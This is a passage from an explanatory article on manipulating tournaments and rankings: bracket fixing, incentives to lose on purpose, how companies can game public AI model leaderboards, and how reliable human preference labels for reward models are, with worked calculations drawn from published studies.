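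Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given player can win is NP-complete even when every result is known. *Fixing Tournaments for Kings, Chokers, and More* (Kim and Williams, 2015) showed that the problem remains hard for a king who beats a quarter of the field, although a king who beats half can always win. The paper's exact method takes roughly 2^*n* time.

This hardness is weak protection against a dishonest organiser, because the hard cases are specially constructed. Aziz and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for results that follow a ranking with a fixed number of upsets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (2026) notes that one can tell immediately whether the organiser's favourite can win if that player belongs to no cycle, since such a player can win only by being unbeaten. Stanton and Vassilevska Williams describe experiments in which Tyrel Russell, using data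 from tennis, basketball and hockey, could quickly find a winning bracket for a player or establish that there was none.

Real competitions also restrict the draw. In a men's professional tennis event with 32 players, eight are seeded. The top two seeds cannot meet before the final, the top four cannot meet before the semi-finals, and none of the eight can meet before the quarter-finals. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) showed that such rules can prevent even a king who beats everyone but one opponent from winning. Suppose that opponent is one of the top two seeds and loses only to the other. The two seeds cannot meet before the final, so the opponent always reaches the final and the king cannot win.

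The effect of seeding in the eight-player example depends on the number of seeds. If players 1 to 4 are seeds, each first-round match has exactly one of them, so 8 cannot meet 7 in the first round and cannot win. If only 1 and 2 are seeds, the rule protects them by placing them in opposite halves, where they already are in all 24 brackets that 8 wins. Those brackets are still allowed, but the total falls from 315 to 180, so 8's chance of winning in a random draw rises from 7.6 to 13.3 percent.

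When results are random and the field is large, seeding makes little difference to what an organiser who knows who would beat whom can do. Manurangsi and Suksompong proved that, with any number of seeds, error rates of order log *n*/*n* are enough to make it likely that every player has some bracket they would win. The error rate can differ between pairs, as long as it never falls below that level.

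### Losing on purpose

Competitors can exploit a format too. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) describes two well-known cases. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose group matches. An upset had given one of the world's best pairs a low place in the knockout draw, and other pairs hoped to put off facing it by losing. At the 1982 football World Cup, a narrow West German win over Austria would send both teams through and eliminate Algeria. After West Germany scored early, neither side made much effort.

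In a knockout on its own, no team can benefit individually from losing, because the loser is eliminated. Two teams may still benefit jointly if one lets the other win, for example if they share a sponsor or one pays the other.

To measure this, Schneider and colleagues consider rules that use the results of all the matches to choose a winner, possibly at random. Each rule must choose a Condorcet winner, a team that has beaten every other, if there is one. If two teams fix the match between them, their gain is the increase in the probability that one of them wins the tournament.

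No such rule can keep every pair's gain below one third. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities that the rule chooses A, B and C, so *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. If C deliberately loses to A, then A has beaten both others and must win. The chance that A or C wins rises from *a* + *c* to 1, a gain of *b*. In the same way, A and B can gain *c* if A loses to B, and B and C can gain *a* if B loses to C. The three gains add up to 1, so at least one is one third or more. Adding teams that lose to all three extends the proof to any larger competition.

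A knockout with a random bracket achieves this limit. Suppose *j* beats *i*, and consider a bracket in which the pair would gain if *j* lost to *i* on purpose. The two teams must meet, and *j* must be due to lose to someone later. Let *k* be the last team on *j*'s path that would beat it. Schneider and colleagues turn this bracket into two others in which the pair gains nothing. In one, they exchange the parts of the bracket that produce *i* and *k*, so *j* loses to *k* before it can meet *i*. In the other, they exchange the parts that produce *j* and *k*, so if *j* meets *i*, no later opponent can beat *j* and it has no reason to lose. Further exchanges ensure that each bracket that helps the pair leads to two of its own that don't, so at most a third of all brackets can help the pair.

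In the eight-player example, players 1 and 8 together win 252 of the 315 brackets, or 80 percent. If 8 agreed to lose to 1, 1 would be unbeaten and win every bracket, so the pair would gain 20 percentage points.

This guarantee holds only if the teams do not know the bracket when they fix the match. Once they have seen it, losing on purpose may turn a certain defeat for the pair into a certain win. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the bracket as late as possible.

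Choosing the team with the most wins, as a league table does, is the worst case for match-fixing by two teams. If an odd number of teams, *n*, are arranged in a circle, and each beats the half of the others that come after it and loses to the rest, then all the teams have the same number of wins. However the rule breaks ties, at least one pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most 2/*n* of winning the tournament. If the team that would have won their match loses it on purpose, the other takes the outright lead and is certain to win the tournament. With 101 teams, the pair's combined chance rises from at most 2 percent to 100 percent.

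Small differences between knockout formats also matter. In one format, teams enter in random order and each newcomer plays the latest winner. Suppose a very strong team loses only to one opponent, which loses to everyone else. The strong team wins the tournament about half the time, since it usually needs that opponent to be eliminated before it enters. If the opponent agrees to lose to it, the strong team always wins, so the pair's combined chance of winning rises by close to one half. Two other formats limit this gain to at most one third for any pair. In Randomized Death Match, two random surviving teams play each time and the loser leaves. In Randomized King of the Hill, a random team plays all the others and wins the tournament if it is unbeaten. Otherwise, it leaves along with every team it beat, and the process repeats with the rest.

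### Uncertain results and partly selfish teams

Teams that can foresee every result gain the most from fixing a match. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, assume instead that results are independent and no team has more than a ½ + ε chance in any match. They proved that the best possible limit on a pair's gain is then

ε/3 + 2ε²/3,

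and that both a random bracket and Randomized Death Match achieve it.

The three-team cycle shows where the formula comes from. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability *q* = ½ + ε, and a random team goes straight to the final. By symmetry, A and C start with a combined chance of ⅔. If C agrees to lose to A, their chance becomes

- *q* if A and C play first, since A must then beat B;
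- *q* + (1 − *q*)² if A and B play first;
- *q*² + (1 − *q*) if B and C play first.

The average of these is (2 − *q* + 2*q*²)/3. Subtracting ⅔ leaves *q*(2*q* − 1)/3, which equals Ding and Weinberg's formula.

| Highest chance of winning any match | Largest gain for a pair |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 4% |
| 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 100% | 33.3% |

Larger groups can gain more. Schneider and colleagues proved that, under any rule that always chooses an unbeaten team, some group of *k* teams can gain at least (*k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1), which approaches one half as *k* grows. They conjectured that such a rule could hold the gain to this minimum. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some group size, no such rule can limit the gain to one half.

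A limit on the absolute gain from a deliberate loss can still give a pair with no chance of winning a substantial one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and A, and D beats A and B. A team must win two matches to win a four-team knockout, but A and B can each beat only one team, so neither can be champion. If A deliberately loses to B, B can beat both A and C. B plays A and then C in one of the three possible brackets, so the pair's chance rises from zero to one third. In Randomized Death Match, the same deliberate loss raises the pair's chance from 2/9 to one third, a 1.5-fold increase.

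*How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, September 2026) proves that no pair of teams can raise its combined chance of winning Randomized Death Match by more than this factor of 3/2. The best previous limit was 7/2. No rule that always chooses an unbeaten team when there is one can do better than 3/2, because in the three-team cycle some pair starts with a combined chance of at most ⅔ and can raise it to 1.

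In *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024) studied teams that care about their partner but care more about themselves. They introduced this model because teams collude less often in practice than the earlier results suggest. A team loses on purpose only if the pair's combined gain is more than λ times the chance of winning that the team itself gives up. Completely selfless teams have λ = 0, and higher values mean more selfish teams.

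In the three-team cycle, where each team has a one-third chance of winning the tournament, a team that loses a match on purpose gives up its one third, and the pair's combined chance rises by one third. Teams with λ below 1 would therefore fix the match, and no other division of the chances among the three teams prevents this. Until 2026, the best known rule removed the incentive only for teams with λ of at least 11. Ding and colleagues designed a rule that removes it for teams with λ of at least 2.

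Under their rule, each loss divides a team's score by three, and the team also gets credit for the scores of the teams it has beaten. A team gets a bonus if it has beaten an opponent who has no other losses. The bonus discourages the team from losing that match on purpose, which could make the opponent an unbeaten champion. Pennock and colleagues conjectured that a rule exists for λ = 1, but nobody has found one.

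## Manipulating public rankings of AI models

The organiser of a knockout tournament can favour a player by arranging the bracket. Even without a bracket, public rankings of AI models are open to manipulation, because companies decide how many models to enter and anyone can vote.

The best-known of these rankings began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers from several universities. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Anyone can see the ranking for free, but companies pay for evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

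### From votes to scores

A user of the arena types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, then votes for the better one or declares a tie. Votes between models that the user chose by name do not count towards the public ranking. Because the models have not all faced the same opponents, the arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the remaining votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model. It displays the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. Between closely matched models, a lead of 7 points adds about one percentage point to the chance of winning.

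The table shows some of the scores for 16–22 November 2026 from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column is calculated from the scores and counts a tie as half a win.

| Place | Model | Score | Leader's chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 | 52.3% |
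| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53.4% |
| 18 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1490 | 55.3% |

Only 2 points separated the models in places 7 to 10. Even if the leader's 7-point advantage over second place is real, the two would need about 6,700 direct votes for the majority to have a 95 percent chance of favouring the better one. Most pairs have received only tens or hundreds of votes. The fitted scores also include votes against other opponents, but small leads remain uncertain, and IT之家 advises readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

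The scores measure what users prefer, which may differ from what a model can do. Souissi (2026) found in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that in early November OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in users' votes.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can test several versions of a model in the arena under code names before it releases one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these versions. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 pairs of answers and asked each model who had made it. The arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the study did not affect the ranking. They found 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

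Publishing only the best result makes a model look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model with a true score of 1500, and each copy gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. A copy's share of wins has a standard deviation of 50/√1,000 = 1.6 percentage points, or 11 points of score. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy will score about 1517 on average. The chance that all ten copies score below 1500 is 1 in 1,024.

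| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best score, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

In the November ranking, 17 extra points would have lifted the model in seventh place level with the one in second.

Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation. The summary of their results gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but the main text of the revised paper gives about 50 points from testing twenty. The arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the original simulation only drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended on how wide the researchers had made the curve. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is close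 to the 14 points in the table, which ignores ties and so slightly overstates the noise.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. For the best of ten versions to gain 100 points on average, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is far more than the noise in 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. LMArena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. This is a fair defence of the published score, which would be roughly right if most of the gain were real, but a company allowed only one entry would still be at a disadvantage.

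Singh and colleagues also ran a small live experiment in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. As the arena pointed out, a 17-point gap is unremarkable because both scores had margins of error of about 20 points. A company could still exploit such a gap by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, but it is impossible to tell from two scores how much of that gap was luck.

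Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and the arena depends on its reputation. The arena's operators deny favouring large companies. They say that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

New votes reduce the effect of a lucky start. If the best of the ten copies collects 3,000 more votes after its release and keeps its original 1,000, the average excess falls from 17 points to about 4. If the arena discards the original votes, the excess disappears. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the model's score would carry a provisional label until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a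 similar label to any model that was first tested anonymously, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. It still allows companies to test several versions.

More votes do not help if the version in the arena differs from the one released to the public. The arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The arena now requires written confirmation that the two versions are identical if a model appears on the ranking before its public release.

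### What companies learn from taking part

Testing also gives companies the prompts that users type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received about 30 percent.

To test whether training on arena data helps, researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against another company's model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena. The copy trained on 70 percent arena data won 49.9 percent, but it scored slightly lower than the first copy on a general knowledge test. The arena's operators objected that an AI model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment does not show how human votes would change. It does show that a model can improve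 on arena-style prompts without improving more generally.

Retiring models can also distort the scores, because users' prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with model B beating model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. When most of the prompts switched to the second kind, removing D changed the order of the remaining models. D's old results still counted, but it got no new results from the tasks it was good at. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, while the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

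### Entering near-copies

A company can benefit from luck even without private testing, by publicly entering several nearly identical models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket. If *n* companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/*n* chance of coming first. If one of them enters *k* copies instead, its chance becomes

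*k*/(*k* + *n* − 1).

With ten companies, entering ten copies raises a company's chance from 10 percent to 53 percent.

They proved that, with enough models and votes, adding a copy helps any company whose model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the company cares about. The proof assumes that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the advantage comes from the limited number of votes and not from a poor model of how people vote.

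To estimate the size of the advantage, the researchers treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores and simulated new votes. With one extra copy, some models gained seven places or more. The gains were largest in specialised rankings such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller in the main text ranking. They were also small for the very best and worst models, whose scores were further apart.

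Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each company to rank its own models. The arena then lowers any model's score to that of the lowest-scoring model its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies, which happen to score 1069 and 1052. If it ranked the luckier copy first, the scores stand. If it ranked the other copy first, both get 1052. The company cannot know in advance which copy will be lucky, so its best score averages 1060.5, the same as if it had entered one copy.

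In the simulations, this rule removed almost all of the gain from copies. It also reduced the number of pairs of models ranked in the wrong order, often by tens, because companies' rankings of their own models added information. The improvement disappeared only when those rankings were very inaccurate.

Companies may also have reasons to misreport how their own models compare. If a company's best chance of winning is in a ranking of open-weight models, it may rank its open model above a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model cannot pull the open one down. The researchers suggest applying the rule separately within each ranking to remove this incentive. In a live arena, a company could also keep adding copies of a model, ranking each new one above the others, until one scored well.

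### When two votes decide first place

First place can depend on very few votes even when nobody manipulates the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model.

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and pick two models with similar scores.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
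3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

The last step means that every reversal the test reports is real. The test may still miss some, because step 2 is an approximation.

| Data | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
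| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote affects a model's score in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. A loss to an opponent that the model is expected to beat 90 percent of the time therefore counts 1.8 times as much as a loss to an equal.

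Even so, one vote has little effect. For a model with 4,000 votes, mostly against close rivals, removing one such loss raises the score by about 0.16 points. Removing two would overturn a lead of about 0.3 points, at which the leader would be expected to beat the other model 50.04 percent of the time. The random error in a score based on 4,000 votes is more than 5 points, so there was already little reason to trust such a lead.

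This kind of removal is very different from a typical error, because the test looks for the most damaging of about 1.65 billion possible pairs among 57,477 votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The test is still a useful reason not to read much into first place. Margins of error are a similar reason for caution, but they are not always enough. Huang and colleagues also found cases where the intervals singled out one leader, but removing a few votes meant that it no longer ranked first alone.

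The broad order is much more secure. Two models that are 100 points apart, with 1,000 votes each, differ by more than six standard errors, so sampling noise is very unlikely to reverse them. In a crowded part of the ranking, an error of 10 points can move a model several places, but the models it passes are of similar quality. A headline about a new leader could therefore easily be wrong, but a company that picks the wrong model from the top ten may lose little.

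MT-bench's ranking was more stable than the arenas' rankings, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Better judgements and questions can make real differences between models easier to see. But MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may be larger. The AI judge's ranking on MT-bench was fairly stable too, so the use of experts probably doesn't fully explain the result. Basketball rankings were about as fragile as those from the AI judge's votes in Chatbot Arena, and 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

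### False votes

Small gaps also make it easier to change a ranking with dishonest votes. Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that about a thousand false votes could alter the ranking in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena. Rui Min and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top places. These results show that the scoring was vulnerable without better protection, not that anyone has rigged the live ranking.

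Careless votes change a ranking much less efficiently because most of their effects cancel out. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10 percent of the votes with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places.

Proposed defences include requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote, and detecting suspicious voting patterns. Hays and colleagues mention putting models of similar quality into groups instead of giving each its own rank, which would also affect the other kinds of manipulation. A few extra points would then make no difference to most models, though those near the edge of a group could still benefit.

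## How reliable human preference judgements are

Even honest judgements contain errors. The theorems about rankings mostly assume that each comparison is right more than half the time and that errors are independent. Measurements of people can test these assumptions, but it is easy to confuse three different quantities:

- how often two annotators agree with each other
- how often one annotator gives the same answer again later
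- how often an annotator chooses an answer known to be right.

Two people who always prefer the longer answer will agree with each other, and with their own earlier choices, whether or not the longer answer is better.

### Agreement between annotators

If two annotators each have an independent error rate *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − *p*)² + *p*².

Solving for the error rate gives *p* = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. Agreement of 68 percent, for example, implies that each annotator is wrong 20 percent of the time.

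In early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that the people who compared responses for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63 percent of the time. More recently, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and they agreed only 56 percent of the time.

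Researchers often correct agreement for chance, using measures such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When there are two equally common answers, kappa is 2 × agreement − 1. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers. Kappa between two people averaged 0.68 when both picked a side, which by this formula is about 84 percent agreement.

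| Agreement | Implied error rate | Majority of 11 wrong, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 73% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 84% | 9% | 0.01% |

These error rates depend on the formula's assumptions. If some pairs are harder than others, the formula underestimates the average error rate. Suppose annotators are always right on half the pairs and guess at random on the rest. Two annotators would then agree 75 percent of the time, which implies an error rate of about 15 percent, but the true average is 25 percent. Difficulty varies in practice. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) collected three judgements on each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Kappa was 0.52 overall but 0.78 for one of the easier match-ups.

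Annotators also disagree about when to declare a tie. The five people who compared AI answers had an alpha of only 0.47 when ties counted as a separate answer, and 63 percent of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Two people may see the same small difference and disagree only about whether it is worth reporting. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of aesthetic judgement described earlier, some annotators never declared a tie, while others did so for up to 25.7 percent of pairs.

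Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *PresenceBench* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between the two raters was 0.959 when they judged whether answers were correct, but 0.551 when they chose the better answer. That difference is not necessarily all error, because people can agree on the facts and still want different things from an answer.

### The same person, later

Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from people changing their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of AI responses again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They were consistent in 73.9 percent of comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. The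 researchers then left the slight preferences out of their main test.

If a person's repeated answers were independent draws with a single error rate, self-agreement of 68 percent would again imply a rate of 20 percent. Taking the majority of several answers from the same person would then remove most of the errors. But an error that the person repeats every time, such as one caused by a misunderstanding, would not lower self-agreement.

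We can separate the two kinds of disagreement by comparing both measurements on the same pairs. Let *q* be a person's chance of choosing A over B, and suppose that repeated answers are independent given *q*. Then

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × the variance of *q* across people.

Votes can split evenly between A and B because annotators have stable but opposing preferences, or because they choose at random. If half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, each annotator gives the same answer every time they are asked, but two different annotators agree only 50 percent of the time. If everyone tosses a coin, annotators agree with their own earlier answers 50 percent of the time and with each other 50 percent of the time.

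Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were fairly consistent with themselves. They rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. But different people's ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.445, and asking each person again would have done little to reduce their disagreement.

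In the largest of these repeat studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details randomized each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

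On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. The 20 percent rate is closer to guessing than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin on all six showings of a pair would depart from their most common answer 34 percent of the time on average, rather than 50. The rate is below 50 because the most common answer is identified only after all six responses are in.

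Some of the changes were not random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer details about the patients. A later answer may therefore reflect a changed view rather than a second attempt at the same judgement. Fatigue or mood could also shift many answers in one sitting, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sets out a framework for auditing such shifts. Either effect would break the assumption that errors are independent.

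### Agreement with a known answer

People can agree and still be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires questions with known answers. In the experiments described earlier, people were wrong about 6 percent of the time when comparing circles and 40 percent when comparing numbers of spelling mistakes. Such tests are harder to design for AI responses, because the right answer usually has to come from another judgement that could also be wrong.

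*VideoJudge* (2025) created answers of different intended quality and asked two people to pick the better one in 250 difficult pairs. They agreed 94.8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, each would be wrong about 2.7 percent of the time, and both would be wrong on fewer than one pair in a thousand. But both chose the answer intended to be worse in 4.4 percent of pairs. Their average error rate was about 7 percent, more than twice the estimate that assumes independence.

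Either the two people made some of the same mistakes, or some of the reference labels were wrong. Both are plausible, because the labels came from an AI system that wrote answers to match a target rating and checked them.

The same difficulty affects *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). People rated the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In 41 of the other 57, or 72 percent, they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 82 percent, and some of the disagreements may be the AI judge's mistakes.

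When the right answer isn't known, researchers often use expert judgements as the reference instead. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and AI models with the human coders behind 14 research papers. Average agreement with the coders (alpha) was 0.199 for the crowd workers and 0.329 for the AI models, neither of which is high. The models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers.

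### Inconsistent ratings and harm labels

Low self-agreement may mean that some annotators have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine annotations. They analysed PRISM, in which people scored AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Both analyses use ratings, which can vary considerably without changing which of two items a person prefers.

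The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. However, a check in the paper's appendix, with the same similarity threshold but 43,933 PRISM pairs, gives 54.9 percent, so the PRISM figure depends on which pairs are counted.

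In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person probably had no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These categories are the researchers' interpretations, and they describe only cases already selected for a large change in score.

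In PluriHarms, people's ratings changed with the wording of a prompt. Two prompts asked in different words how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The average rating for the reactor prompts fell from 79.6 with one wording to 64.7 with the other. Random changes would mostly cancel out over about 90 people, so the wording seems to have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction.

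To measure each annotator's consistency more broadly, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm.

1. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, calculate the variance of the person's ratings.
2. Draw random groups of the same size from all of that person's ratings, and calculate their average variance.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.

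A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts. A lower ratio means the ratings are more consistent. Dividing by the person's own variance keeps the measure from penalising someone for using the whole scale.

The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The ratio correlated with the average harm rating at −0.65. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6 percent of prompts. If so, the choice of annotators can matter as much to a safety dataset as the method for combining their answers.

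The 13-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. If both halves supplied similar numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". The majority label changed for 17 prompts when the draws came from only the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they came from only the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent figure for labels.

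The changed labels also don't show which version was right. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones may get a higher ratio than someone who rates them all as severe. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

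Age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 annotators, so they would be of little use for screening out inconsistent annotators in advance. In the fitted model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between annotators for about a ninth. Repeating a few items for every annotator and looking for topics that produce unstable answers are therefore more promising than recruiting a particular kind of person.

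### What a noise estimate counts

Repeated items are rare in the datasets used to train reward models, so researchers have looked for errors in other ways. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, to five common datasets.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
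| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 47.77% |

Tools of this kind train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and flag those that contradict its predictions strongly enough. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged labels only as potentially noisy, since either the annotator or the model may be wrong. A model that had learned nothing would contradict about half of a balanced set of labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

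If 60 percent of people prefer one response and 40 percent the other, even a perfect model would predict the majority's choice and contradict the 40 percent of labels that honestly record the minority's. Pan and colleagues also study models that judge each response separately. A comparison shows only that one response was better than another, so the better of two poor answers can easily look mislabelled when judged alone. This may partly explain the high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP, which consist of comparisons.

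A low figure does not prove that the labels are accurate either. If nearly all annotators preferred longer answers, the model would learn to predict that preference. Labels that matched it would appear correct, and the tool would flag the few annotators who had chosen a better but shorter answer.

### Errors that annotators share

Suppose annotators compare a short correct answer with a long, confident one that contains a mistake, and each has a 70 percent chance of preferring the long answer. The majority of 11 independent annotators is then wrong about 92 percent of the time. Adding more votes makes the result worse because each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right about this pair.

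Such pairs can be hard to notice in a dataset where most judgements are right, for example, if they make up a fifth of all pairs and annotators are wrong on only 10 percent of the rest.

| Votes per pair | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% |
| 3 | 17.9% |
| 5 | 17.4% |
| 11 | 18.5% |
| 101 | 20.0% |

The first few votes correct mistakes on ordinary pairs, but later votes mainly strengthen the wrong answer on the misleading ones. Two annotators would agree 77 percent of the time, and a developer who put this into the agreement formula would infer an error rate of 13 percent. With 11 independent votes per pair, the developer would then expect about 0.1 percent of majorities to be wrong, but the true figure is 18.5 percent.

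Such a tendency is a realistic concern, since the preference for better documents among the lawyers in the first section was associated largely with length. A preference for a confident tone would have the same effect whenever the more confident answer was not the more accurate one.

One way to express the cost of shared errors is as an effective number of votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation ρ with one another, the effective number is

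*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

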